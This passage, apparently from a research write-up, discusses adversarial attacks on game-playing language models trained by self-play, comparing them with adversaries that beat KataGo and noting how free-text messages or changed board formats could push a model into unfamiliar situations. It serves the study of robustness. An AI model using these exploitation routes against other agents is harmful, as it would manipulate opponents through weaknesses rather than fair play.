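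This result is encouraging because the test used a new learner against a frozen, game-trained language model, but it is much weaker evidence than the repeated attacks on KataGo. The same kind of attacker had beaten GPT-OSS-120B, so it could learn the game, but a longer attack or a different starting point might have succeeded, as some later attacks did against KataGo. Unlike games such as Go, Trust-and-Split also has a simple policy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response.

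### From Go programs to language models

Pretraining could protect a language model from some weaknesses that self-play does not reveal. For example, the pretraining data might include a description of the cyclic attack on KataGo. A developer could also add a warning about the attack to the model's prompt without retraining it. AlphaStar's results suggest that human examples can also supply strategies that trial and error would seldom discover.

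A model does not necessarily use all the information in its activations when it chooses a move. Nagar and Tan gave their tic-tac-toe models boards that could never arise in a legal game. A classifier using the models' activations could distinguish these boards perfectly from ordinary ones, yet the models responded to both in the same way. Larger models may be better at using such information, but experiments with small ones cannot settle this.

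Text could also give an opponent many more ways to create unfamiliar situations. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. In a bargaining game with 20-word messages, a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible sequences, most of them nonsense. Messages can help an attacker even if they don't affect the payoffs, as the adversaries in Simple Push showed.

How much this sensitivity matters depends on what the environment passes from one player to the other. SPIRAL's environment extracts a move from each reply, so a tic-tac-toe opponent cannot use its reasoning to confuse the other player. The opponent also cannot redraw the board in a different format, so it could not exploit the drop from 73% to 44%. The sensitivity would be easier to exploit in a negotiation where players write their own offers and arguments.

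Tic-tac-toe is also too small to test for the kind of weakness found in KataGo. It has 5,478 legal positions, and Nagar and Tan could train on most of them. A closer comparison would need a language model that plays a large game well, an adversary trained against a frozen copy of that model, and another adversary trained against any repaired version.
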